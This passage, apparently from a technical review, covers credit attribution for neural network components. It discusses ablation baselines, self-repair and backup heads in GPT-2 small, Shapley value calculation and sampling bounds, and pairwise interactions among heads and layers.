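If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the false version, setting it to 3 removes the information about which version the model was given. Setting it to 0 instead puts it 3 below that midpoint, whereas the false statement puts it only 1 below, so the model receives an exaggerated signal for "false".

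An average taken over equal numbers of true and false statements is close to neutral overall, but not for every pair. When a neuron's two activations are close together, even a small distance from the midpoint gives a large dose, and Ahmad and colleagues recorded doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1. In GPT-2 small, replacing a head with its average gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for one head and 8% for another. Resampling from a balanced pool leaves the signal nearly unchanged about half the time and swaps it almost fully the other half. If the borrowed value comes from a statement with the same answer, the signal is still there, so a leave-one-out value of zero on that run is not informative about the component.

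### The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case of misleading zeros in a transformer is GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect-object identification, a name-completion task. The three main heads, called name-movers, copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads can take over from them. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero, separately and together, and measured how far the margin fell from its intact value of 2.57.

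| Heads removed | Separate removals, summed | Removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects of removing the eleven heads one at a time add up to 0.67, but removing them all together does 1.9 times that damage. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects.

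The heads' direct contributions to the margin show where the compensation came from. In the intact model, the name-movers contributed 2.52, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. After Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers, the backups contributed 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. The backups thus made up 1.11 of the lost 2.52. The other heads, which as a group had lowered the margin in the intact model, made up 1.16, slightly more than half of the compensation.

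Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups' response helped preserve the margin. They removed the name-movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. Other parts of the network must also support the right name, because accuracy was still 71.4% with all eleven heads removed.

Using a better replacement value does not solve the problem. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, then measured how often a backup ranked above a head that was not a backup. This happened 60% of the time when they replaced outputs with zeros and 75% when they used averages, compared with 50% by chance. Resampled values and random noise gave results in between. Removing the name-movers first and looking for heads whose effect then grows works much better, but so do some checks that remove nothing, such as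 measuring how strongly each head attends to the right name.

### Self-repair before 2026

Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped this circuit, suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) ruled that out as a general explanation by finding similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family trained without dropout.

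McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as prompts about which sport an athlete plays. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from later attention layers contributing more. The rest came from late MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. These layers normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer supporting that answer was ablated.

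A toy model in the same paper separates the two responses. A component x passes on an input u, a later component adds f, and the output is x + f. In what McGrath and colleagues call erasure, f is always −x, so the output is always 0. In self-repair, f is 0 while x works and becomes u when x is removed, so the output is always u. Removing x doesn't change the output in either case, even though x had no influence on the output under erasure and was its only source under self-repair.

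Both kinds of response occur in the name-completion circuit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studies a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of a word already in the text when earlier layers predict that it will come next. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses "love". In the name-completion task it suppresses the correct name, and it has less to suppress when the name-movers are removed. This head and a similar one account for 39% of the self-repair in that task. The backups instead attend less to a name while the name-movers are copying it, and more once the name-movers stop.

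Rushing and Nanda then looked for self-repair in ordinary text by ablating single heads in several families of models. They found that it was common but partial, and that it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model predicted better without the head. They roughly estimated that normalisation accounts for about 30% of self-repair. They traced another part to small sets of neurons that counteract a head's output, and do so less when the head is removed. They concluded that a single explanation was unlikely.

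### Fixed gains or dormant backups

Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is a single explanation after all. In their account, later components already respond to an earlier component at a fixed rate in the intact network, and ablating that component reveals this response rather than switching on a new one.

They tested this on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose λ applied to these core neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units, most of them single neurons, contributed to the margin. They describe the result with a straight line:

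E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the later unit's contribution to the margin. The term "own" is its contribution when the core's signal is neutral, and the fixed gain γ is the rate at which its contribution changes with the signal. A unit with a negative γ contributes more as the core's signal weakens.

For one neuron in the Mistral model, both own and γ are about −0.4 on true statements. The neuron lowers the margin by 0.8 in a normal run (λ = 1), by 0.4 when the core's signal is neutral, and by nothing when the signal is reversed. These contributions all follow the same linear function of λ. An experimenter who compares only the normal and neutral runs sees the contribution rise by 0.4 and may wrongly conclude that the neuron has changed its behavior to compensate for the lost signal.

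After correcting for multiple tests, 68 of the 81 units had a gain reliably different from zero, negative for 52 and positive for 16. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads that the name-movers can influence followed the law, all with negative gains. The head that McDougall and colleagues had studied had by far the largest gain.

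These results are better evidence for a graded response than for an exactly linear one. A quadratic curve predicted the responses at doses of ½ and −½ more accurately than a line did, and the responses level off beyond a dose of −1. The figure of 68 out of 81 is weak evidence of how common such gains are in a whole network, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The results for GPT-2 small depend heavily on the measurements from the intact model. Without those measurements, two of the seven heads no longer qualify, and a head that the name-movers cannot influence now qualifies.

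For this circuit, the evidence favours a continuous response that is already present before ablation, although Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant parts that become active when the main heads fail. They weakened the name-movers in stages and measured how much the margin depended on the backups. When a quarter, half and three quarters of the name-movers' output was gone, this dependence had risen by about the same fraction of its eventual increase. The backups were also partly active from the start, contributing 0.57 in the intact model.

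Gong and colleagues use head 6 in layer 10 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name-movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable response in the same head. Differences between the experiments might explain the conflicting results. Gong and colleagues set three heads to zero, while Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in two and measured the later head's total effect, including what it does through other components. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component that had no response in the intact model but became active under ablation would contradict their account, and that this could happen in other settings.

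### What each account implies for a zero

Removing components completely cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Suppose a core head adds 1.0 to the margin, and consider three ways a later head might respond to it.

| Later head | Its contribution with the core at full, half and zero strength | Leave-one-out: core | Leave-one-out: later head | Drop when both are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
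| Gradual backup | 0, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Switching backup | 0, 0, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Fixed opposition | −0.6, −0.3, 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Every removal gives the same result for the gradual backup, which has a fixed gain, as for the switching backup, which does not, so only the run at half strength distinguishes them. In both cases, removing the two heads together does more damage than the sum of the separate removals, so the figure of 1.9 for GPT-2 small is compatible with either backup.

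If backups respond gradually, a later head's leave-one-out value is 0 only at the core's normal strength, and weakening the core a little is enough to show that the head matters. If backups switch on abruptly, the experimenter has to weaken the core past the switching point to show this. In both cases, the core's low value of 0.4 means that the intact network relies entirely on the core and that a partial substitute takes over when the core is removed.

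With fixed opposition, 0.4 is the core's net effect, its own 1.0 minus the 0.6 of opposition that it provokes. Nothing replaces the core when it is removed, which matters when outputs are scored as right or wrong. Suppose the rest of the network contributes −0.3 to the margin. With either kind of backup, the margin is 0.7 in the full system, 0.3 without the core and −0.3 without both heads. Each head therefore has a leave-one-out value of 0 for correctness, although the system needs at least one of them to answer correctly. With fixed opposition, the margin is 0.1 in the full system and −0.3 without the core, so the core's value is 1. Removing the core also removes the opposition, so the margin falls by less than 1.0, but the answer still becomes wrong because only the core was supporting it. If the core's value for correctness had been 0 in this case, the rest of the network would have been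 enough to get the answer right.

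## Calculating and estimating Shapley values

Calculating Shapley values requires the scores of many more coalitions than leave-one-out does. An experimenter can work out the values by hand for a small system, but usually estimates them by sampling for a large one.

### One system in full

The earlier example system has two documents, A and B, and a component C that reads them. The answer is right if C and at least one of the documents are present. The three components can be ordered in six ways, and each order has exactly one pivotal component.

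| Order | Score after each addition | Pivotal component |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 0, 1 | C |
| A, C, B | 0, 1, 1 | C |
| B, A, C | 0, 0, 1 | C |
| B, C, A | 0, 1, 1 | C |
| C, A, B | 0, 1, 1 | A |
| C, B, A | 0, 1, 1 | B |

C is pivotal in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each, so the Shapley values of C, A and B are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as the subset formula gives. Their leave-one-out values of 1, 0 and 0 also add up to 1, so a correct total doesn't guarantee that redundant components get any credit.

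### The same answer from an expansion

The calculation also works without listing orders. Let each letter stand for 1 when its component is present and 0 when it is absent. The score is then

v = AC + BC − ABC

AC is 1 only when A and C are both present, and BC is 1 only when B and C are both present. When all three components are present, these two terms add up to 2, so −ABC brings the total back to 1. Dividing each term equally among its components and adding up each component's shares gives the Shapley values.

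| Term | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| BC | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −ABC | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Total | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Ghorbani and Zou explain the equal division in an appendix to *Neuron Shapley* by adapting Shapley's original proof. Suppose a score is 1 when every member of some group R is present and 0 otherwise. A component outside R never changes this score, so it gets no credit. The r members of R are symmetric, so they get equal credit. Their credits add up to 1 by efficiency, so each member gets 1/r. Additivity then lets the experimenter add up a component's shares from all the terms.

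Any score can be expanded in this way. The coefficient of group R is

c(R) = Σ (−1)^(r − t) × v(T), summed over all coalitions T within R

where t is the number of components in T. For the group ABC, the only coalitions that score 1 are ABC, AC and BC, so the coefficient is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Each score has only one such expansion, and the axioms allow only one way to divide each term. That proves the uniqueness theorem.

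Removing a component deletes every term of the expansion that contains it, so leave-one-out credits each member of a term with the whole term instead of the share that the Shapley value gives. Under leave-one-out, A gets 1 from AC and −1 from ABC, for a total of 0, and C gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

Dividing the terms equally also gives the familiar value of 1/k when any one of k components is enough. With three such components, X, Y and Z, the expansion is

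v = X + Y + Z − XY − XZ − YZ + XYZ

and X's share is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3. For any k, symmetry makes the shares equal and efficiency makes them add up to 1. The same argument applies if the answer needs two of the k components, or all of them. A value of 1/k therefore reflects how many interchangeable components there are, whatever number the system needs. The rule assumes that these k components are the whole system. In the system with C, adding further duplicates of A would also change how much credit goes to C.

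### Exact methods for votes

For some scores, Shapley values can be calculated exactly even with many components. One example is a weighted vote like Serrano's parliament, where a coalition needs a certain total weight, the quota, to win. *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* (Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui, 2021) cites a proof that calculating Shapley values for weighted votes is #P-complete in general, which places it among the hardest counting problems. The calculation is manageable when the weights are whole numbers and the quota q is small. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) gives an algorithm for all n components whose running time grows at most in proportion to n + min(n, q) × q × log q.

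In *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (October 2026), Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis present a result for ensembles, which are groups of classifiers that vote on an answer. They assume that a random draw settles ties. With two possible answers, the score is 1 if most votes are right, 1/2 if there is a tie and 0 if most are wrong. This score is not monotone, because adding classifiers can lower it. Two right votes score 1, but adding two wrong votes makes a tie, which scores 1/2. Algorithms for ordinary weighted votes don't apply, because they assume a fixed quota and a score that never falls as voters are added.

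Sarpe and colleagues use the fact that classifiers with the same vote are interchangeable. After the first vote, a classifier changes the score only by creating or breaking a tie, and always by 1/2, so the algorithm only has to count coalitions that are tied or one vote away from a tie.

With two right voters and one wrong voter, for example, the Shapley values are 7/12, 7/12 and −1/6. The wrong voter's value is negative because it forces a tie when it joins a single right voter. Leave-one-out gives it 0, because the two right voters outvote it in the full ensemble. These values use Sarpe and colleagues' convention of scoring an empty ensemble as 0. If an empty ensemble instead guessed at random and scored 1/2, each value would be 1/6 lower.

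With two possible answers, the running time is proportional to the number of classifiers times the number of test questions. With more answers, it can grow with the cube of the number of classifiers. Sarpe and colleagues' two-answer calculations finished in under a second on their largest datasets, while sampling methods took up to thousands of seconds. But all these methods require a known rule for combining the components. Attention heads in a transformer have no such simple rule, so an experimenter has to run the network on each coalition.

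### The cost of running every coalition

For a single question, calculating exact Shapley values for ten components takes 2^10 = 1,024 runs, one for each coalition, while leave-one-out takes 11. Twenty components have more than a million coalitions, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2.2 × 10^43.

Storing the scores saves a lot of work, because the calculation for every component uses every coalition. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) compares the number of calls to a language model with and without storage. For a prompt divided into ten parts, running each coalition afresh whenever the formula needs it takes 10,240 calls, while storing results takes 1,024. The experimenter can also read leave-one-out and add-one-in from the complete table of scores without any more calls.

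Researchers therefore use exact calculation mainly for small systems. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) divides energy use among requests that a language model processes together. It scores all 255 non-empty coalitions for eight requests and switches to sampling for larger batches.

### Sampling random orders

Sampling replaces the average over all orders with an average over a random selection:

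1. Shuffle the components into a random order.
2. Start with every component removed, restore them one at a time in that order, and score the output after each step.
3. Credit each change in score to the component just restored.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each component's credits.

Mann and Shapley proposed this kind of simulation for voting games, according to *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013). Each order gives one sample of every component's credit. The credits from any single order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so a correct total doesn't show that the experimenter has sampled enough orders.

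Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, gives a sufficient number of orders. To keep the error for one component within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of orders m should satisfy

m ≥ ln(2/δ) × r² / (2ε²)

where r is the range of the component's possible marginal contributions. If the score is monotone, a contribution to a right-or-wrong score is 0 or 1, so r = 1. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes about 740 orders. If adding a component can also turn a right answer wrong, contributions run from −1 to 1, so r = 2 and the number rises to about 2,950.

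These figures are for one component. Ushioda and colleagues show that ln(2n/δ) must replace ln(2/δ) for the guarantee to cover all n components at once. For 144 heads, this requires about 1,730 orders with a monotone score and 6,930 without one. They also give an algorithm that avoids this increase for weighted votes with known weights. Because a heavier voter's value is never smaller than a lighter one's, the algorithm shares the credit from each order among several voters, so about 760 orders are enough for any number of voters.

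An error of 0.05 is large for a system with many components. If 144 heads share a credit of 1, the average value is only 0.007. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes a hundred times as many orders, or about 74,000 for one head under a monotone score.

The actual error is often much smaller than Hoeffding's bound, which has to cover the worst case. For a component that is pivotal in 1% of orders, the standard error after 740 orders is about 0.004, which is still over a third of the component's value. Maleki and colleagues also warn against treating intervals based on the normal distribution as guarantees, since that approximation is exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Nor does an estimate of zero guarantee that the value is zero, since a component that is pivotal in one order in 10,000 has a 93% chance of never being pivotal in a sample of 740.

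To estimate a component's Shapley value for accuracy over a whole set of questions, the experimenter can draw a random question with each random order. Because Shapley values are additive, the same bound then applies with 740 orders in total, rather than 740 per question. The values for individual questions remain uncertain.

Sampling can also be more efficient than simply shuffling the components at random. Maleki and colleagues propose sampling each coalition size separately, so that chance does not leave some sizes with too few samples. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* starts from a simplified model of the system whose Shapley values can be calculated exactly. It then samples orders only to estimate the difference between the simplified model and the real system. The estimate is unbiased even if the simplified model is poor, and it needs fewer samples if the model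 responds similarly to the real system.

### Finding the pivotal component by binary search

Shapley values take much less computation when scores are right-or-wrong and monotone. If the empty system is wrong and the full system is right, adding components in any order gives a run of zeros followed by a run of ones. Only one component in each order is pivotal, and binary search can find it without scoring every step.

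Suppose 64 components are in random order. The experimenter scores the system with the first 32 present. If the answer is wrong, the pivotal component is among the last 32, so the next test uses the first 48. If that answer is right, the pivotal component is in positions 33 to 48. Tests at 40, 36, 38 and 37 might then come out right, wrong, right and wrong, which identifies the component in position 38 as pivotal. This search takes six runs, whereas scoring every intermediate step takes 63.

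The table gives the number of runs per question, including one run each of the full and empty systems where the method requires them.

| | 10 components | 64 components | 144 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 65 | 145 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2.2 × 10^43 |
| 740 orders, scoring every step | 6,662 | 46,622 | 105,822 |
| 740 orders, binary search | up to 2,962 | 4,442 | up to 5,922 |

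With up to 13 components, running every coalition takes fewer evaluations than scoring every step of 740 orders. Binary search is most useful with many components and few questions. Each question needs its own search, because the pivotal component in the same order can differ between questions.

The shortcut fails when adding a component can turn a right answer wrong. Suppose A alone makes the answer right, H makes it wrong again, and F makes it right whatever else is present. In the order A, H, F, the scores after each addition are 1, 0 and 1. The correct credits for this order are 1 for A, −1 for H and 1 for F. Binary search finds only A or only F, depending on where it tests first, and gives H no credit.

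The true Shapley values, averaged over all six orders, are 1/3 for A, −1/6 for H and 5/6 for F. Binary search gives H a value of 0, and A and F values that add up to 1. The true values also add up to 1, so the mistake can't be detected from the total. Counting only changes from wrong to right is also incorrect, because it gives A 1/3 and F 5/6, a total of 7/6. *Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index* (2016) notes that the yes-or-no version of the Shapley value can fail efficiency in this way when a game is not monotone.

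Real models contain harmful components, such as the heads Xu ablated in Pythia 1B. Before relying on binary search, an experimenter can score every step of a few dozen orders and look for right answers that turn wrong. If none do, harm may still occur in other orders, but it is probably rare.

### Neuron Shapley

*Neuron Shapley* showed early on that sampling could work on a large network. In it, Ghorbani and Zou credited the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, for its accuracy. For each random order of the filters, they drew 128 images from a set of 25,000 and removed filters one at a time from the complete network, which gives the same averages as adding them in random order. They tested the results on a separate set of 25,000 images.

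Ghorbani and Zou made the calculation feasible by stopping each order early, which is called truncation. Removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break Inception-v3, and removing more makes almost no difference. Once accuracy fell below a threshold, they therefore counted the remaining contributions as zero. Their appendix gives the threshold as 20% in one place and 10% in another. They report that truncation saved more than 90% of the runs in each order.

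The same fragility limits how much credit redundant filters can get. Suppose a right answer requires ten parts plus at least one of A and B. A is pivotal only if it comes second to last and B comes last, which happens in 1 in 132 orders, so A's Shapley value is less than 0.008. It would be 1/2 if A and B were the whole system. In a network that stops working when a tenth of it is missing, nearly all the credit comes from nearly complete coalitions, so redundant components can get almost as little credit as under leave-one-out.

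Ghorbani and Zou saved further runs with a bandit method. They wanted to identify the 100 most valuable filters and did not need precise values for the rest. After each round they calculated a confidence interval for every filter, then kept sampling only those whose interval included the 100th-largest value. In a test on SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier with 2,976 filters, this took 8.7% of the samples that ordinary sampling needed, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.988. Even with both shortcuts, the calculation for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines.

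Removing the most valuable filters ruined the classifier's accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou also compared ways of ranking filters by their importance for recognising each of four types of object, including zebras and carousels. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition more than removing those with the highest leave-one-out values, the largest weights or the strongest responses. For carousels, removing the top 20 filters reduced accuracy to 8% with the Shapley ranking and to 40% with a ranking by conductance, a method based on gradients.

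The tests for each type of object used only 25 images, so each image counted for four percentage points. They also removed many filters together, which favours a ranking based on joint removals. The results are good evidence that the Shapley ranking finds filters that matter as a group, but they do not show whether the credits are the right size.

Some filters had negative values. When Ghorbani and Zou scored SqueezeNet on a set of faces balanced by gender and skin colour, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on black women from 54.7% to 81.9% and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%.

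They also trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, expecting it to make the filters less dependent on one another. The Shapley values were closer to zero, and almost half the filters could be removed, starting with the least valuable, without much damage to the network's performance. Removing the 30 most valuable filters still destroyed its performance, so dropout had apparently made many filters replaceable, but not all.

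### Attention heads and layers in language models

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied these techniques to the 144 attention heads of XLM-R, a multilingual language model. They measured accuracy on 512 examples in each language and looked for heads with negative Shapley values. In one task, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Removing four to nine such heads raised accuracy in all 15 languages, with statistically significant gains in 12. Accuracy rose from 84.1% to 85.1% in English and from 73.5% to 77.2% in Chinese. Removing the same number of heads at random usually lowered accuracy.

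Their largest gain, in labelling parts of speech in Chinese, is less convincing. Removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%, but removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so part of the improvement did not depend on choosing the right heads.

Held and Yang stopped each removal order once fewer than half the heads remained, whatever the accuracy. This can hide redundancy in a model that still works with half its heads. Suppose either of two heads is enough and no other head matters. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, but averaging only over the first half of the removals gives about 1/4. If the skipped contributions count as zero, the result is about 1/8. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses the same rule. The rule may have little effect on a search for harmful heads, but it makes the values unsuitable for measuring redundancy.

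*Neuron Shapley* and *Shapley Head Pruning* also use a range of 1 in their error bounds, although the contribution of a component that can help or harm has a range of 2, so their stated confidence levels are not strictly justified. In practice the bounds seem wide enough, since Ghorbani and Zou's estimates were closer to those from ordinary sampling than the bounds implied.

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) treated whole layers as components in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*. They estimated Shapley values for the attention and feed-forward layers of two Llama 3 models and Mixtral 8x7B, using accuracy on six sets of questions. The three most valuable layers in each model together received 29% to 37% of the total credit. Most were at or near the start of the network, and removing one of them could lower accuracy to chance. Removing any other layer usually made little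 difference.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems. To save runs, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi removed at most four layers at a time, and only adjacent ones. Their estimates therefore cover only coalitions close to the full model, where Shapley values and leave-one-out are most similar. Either method would give almost no credit to two redundant layers that are far apart.

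The same problem affects sliding-window estimates, which try every combination of layers within a small window and keep all layers outside it. Marini (2026), in *Pruning-aware Shapley values estimation for Large Language Models nonuniform semistructured pruning*, used windows of five blocks, where each block is an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. For a model with 32 blocks, this takes 1,024 measurements. Naudot and colleagues point out that a window of one component is leave-one-out and a window covering the whole system gives the Shapley value. They also prove that windows of intermediate size can violate both efficiency and symmetry.

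The weights given to coalitions within a window also matter. The paper that introduced the method for language models does not state them, so Marini tried two formulas and used whichever worked better for each version of the method. With five blocks in the window and 32 in the model, one formula puts about 88% of its total weight on the coalition that contains every other block, which is leave-one-out, while the other puts 88% on the coalition that lacks all the other blocks in the window. The two formulas therefore estimate different quantities.

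Marini's rankings were still useful for compression. Leaving the two highest-ranked blocks of Llama 2 7B uncompressed gave a perplexity about two-thirds lower than compressing all 32. One version of the method calculated the values by compressing blocks instead of removing them. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) also compresses layers instead of removing them, and samples random orders across the whole model. Values computed this way measure how much compressing a layer hurts performance, which may differ from how much the model depends on that layer.

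*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) samples coalitions separately for each number of remaining layers, so its samples are not limited to coalitions close to the full model. Its score is the original model's perplexity divided by the reduced model's, so the paper does not show how the Shapley values would change under right-or-wrong scoring.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses an approximation based on pairs of heads for the 704 heads of TinyLlama, and finds the most important ones in layers 8 to 16. Such approximations can fail when three or more components interact. For example, dropping the three-way term from AC + BC − ABC gives A and B 1/2 each and C 1. These values sum to 2, but the credit for one right answer should sum to 1.

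### Outputs that vary from run to run

The Shapley axioms assume that each coalition has one score, but when a language model samples its output, the score can change between runs. Suppose an experimenter adds document A and then document B. The score with A alone is used to calculate both credits, as the end point for A's gain and the starting point for B's. If the experimenter runs that coalition twice, once for each calculation, and gets a right answer followed by a wrong one, A and B can each get a credit of 1 for the same right answer.

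Naudot and colleagues worked out which axioms hold under different methods.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new run each time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value, stored results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

They left out additivity because they never combine scores. Averaging over questions does require additivity, which holds for stored results because a Shapley value is a weighted sum of scores.

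The "yes" for null player guarantees zero credit only for a component that never changes the measured score when added. If a system is right 80% of the time both with and without an irrelevant document, a run with the document and a separate run without it will score differently 32% of the time. The document can then get a positive or negative value by chance. Storing results makes the credits add up but doesn't make them more accurate, because each coalition's stored score still comes from a single random run.

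The probability of a right answer is a better target because it is fixed for each coalition, so its Shapley values satisfy all the axioms. Storing each coalition's average over repeated runs and using it throughout the calculation restores efficiency. Averaging alone does not, as Naudot and colleagues note.

When sampling orders, the experimenter can run the system once at each step and use the result to calculate the credits of both neighbouring components. The credits from each order then add up to the difference between its full and empty runs. Their averages over many orders approach the Shapley values for the probability of a right answer. Since chance can turn a right answer wrong at any step, a credit can be −1 even if no component does harm. The range is therefore 2, and the bound is about 2,950 orders. Binary search is unreliable here because one unlucky run can make it search the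 wrong half of the order.

Naudot and colleagues also compared the methods on GPT-4.1 mini, which suggested a diagnosis from four to ten symptoms. They scored each answer by its similarity to the answer to the full prompt. Shapley values from stored results stayed closest to those from fresh runs, leave-one-out values fluctuated most, and a window of three symptoms fell in between. But the reference values were themselves random, so the comparison measures agreement with one noisy calculation. *MeClear* (2026), which divides credit among the stored memories of a language-model agent, fixes the measured scores first to separate errors in the scores from errors due to sampling orders. Sampling more orders then brings the estimates closer to the Shapley values of those measured scores, but only more runs or questions can correct errors in the scores.

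## Finding out which components replace which

Sampling more orders makes the estimate of a Shapley value more precise, but even the exact value does not show how components depend on one another. Consider three systems, each with three interchangeable components and a right-or-wrong score. The systems differ only in how many components they need to produce a right answer.

| A right answer takes | Add-one-in | Contribution when added second | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
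|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Any two of the three | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

As with two components, the Shapley value does not distinguish substitutes from components that only work together. Leave-one-out detects the three components only when all of them are needed, and add-one-in only when any one is enough. When any two are enough, both tests give zero, as they do for an idle component, and only the Shapley value shows that the components matter. This is the case for the three attention heads that each add 1.0 to a margin with an offset of −1.5.

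With three components, the two tests together cover all eight coalitions, so an experimenter who gets zeros on both can work out that any two components are enough. With four components, zeros on both tests no longer show how many are enough. A system that needs any two components and a system that needs any three both produce these zeros, and every component has a Shapley value of 1/4 in either system. The experimenter can distinguish the two systems only by running them with exactly two components present.

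### Measuring whether a model is replaceable

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* proves that a redundant model can have a positive Shapley value, and proposes measuring uniqueness instead. A model's uniqueness is the difference between its responses and the closest weighted average of the other models' responses. If the difference is zero, an operator could replace the model by sending each query to one of the others at random, with the weights as probabilities, and get the same response on average. The weights therefore also show which models can replace it.

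In a simulated test with a dominant model, its clone and a niche specialist, the clone had a high Shapley value and almost no uniqueness. The specialist had the highest uniqueness but a low Shapley value, because it rarely improved the group's performance.

Replaceability also depends on the inputs. The paper compared five language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, hiding varying amounts of the words in each review. With no words hidden, even choosing the closest peer for each review with hindsight could not match the responses of one model, ALBERT. At a masking level of one half, a fixed weighting of peers closely matched each of the five models.

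Like leave-one-out, uniqueness gives two identical models a score of zero, which justifies removing either one but not both. An erratic model can also score high even though removing it would lose nothing useful. The measure also requires components whose responses can be compared directly, such as whole models. An attention head does not answer questions by itself, so inside a network experimenters look at interactions between components instead.

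### Interactions between components

The interaction between A and B is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not add up to:

I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

If two documents each contain the answer, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the answer requires both documents, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If two components each add a fixed amount to the score, it is 0.

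The signs reverse if the experimenter measures damage instead. Let D be the drop in score when components are removed from the full system. The interaction is then

D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

which is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the substitutes and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the joint necessities. The reason is simple. A second substitute adds less than it would have added alone, which makes the interaction negative when adding. Removing a second substitute does more damage than removing it alone, which makes the interaction positive when removing.

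Gong and colleagues measure the interaction between two groups of components as the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. For the name-movers and backups in GPT-2 small, their results give an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. This is positive, which means that each group can partly replace the other.

Three or more components can also interact. These interactions are the coefficients c(R) in the expansion used earlier to calculate Shapley values. When the group is the whole system, measuring the interaction by removing components reverses its sign if the number of components is even and leaves it unchanged if the number is odd.

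In a larger system, a pair's interaction can change with what else is present. The following values are all measured by adding.

| A right answer takes | Pair, third component absent | Pair, third component present | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two of the three | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When a correct answer needs any two of the three components, a given pair is jointly necessary if the third is absent and interchangeable if the third is present. Whether A can replace B therefore depends on which other components are running, and a claim that leaves this out is incomplete. Averaging the two cases, as the Shapley value does for single components, gives −1/2, 0 and 1/2 for the three systems. These values distinguish the systems, but two unrelated components would also get 0.

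Testing every pair of components is practical in small models. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, but they form 487,344 groups of three, and larger groups quickly become too numerous to test. Testing pairs can also miss redundancy, because if any one of three components is enough for a right output, removing two of them from the full system changes nothing.

### Patching in both directions

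Experimenters can use activation patching to run leave-one-out and something close to add-one-in on the same network with little compute. It uses a clean prompt, which the model completes correctly, and a corrupted prompt, altered so that the right answer no longer follows. Noising puts one component's corrupted activation into the clean run, while denoising puts one component's clean activation into the corrupted run.

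Heimersheim and Nanda compare noising and denoising on a small hypothetical circuit in which components A and B feed a component C, and only C connects to the output. If C is active only when both A and B are, corrupting any of the three in the clean run breaks the answer, so noising finds the whole circuit. Restoring only A or only B in the corrupted run does not fix the answer, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C.

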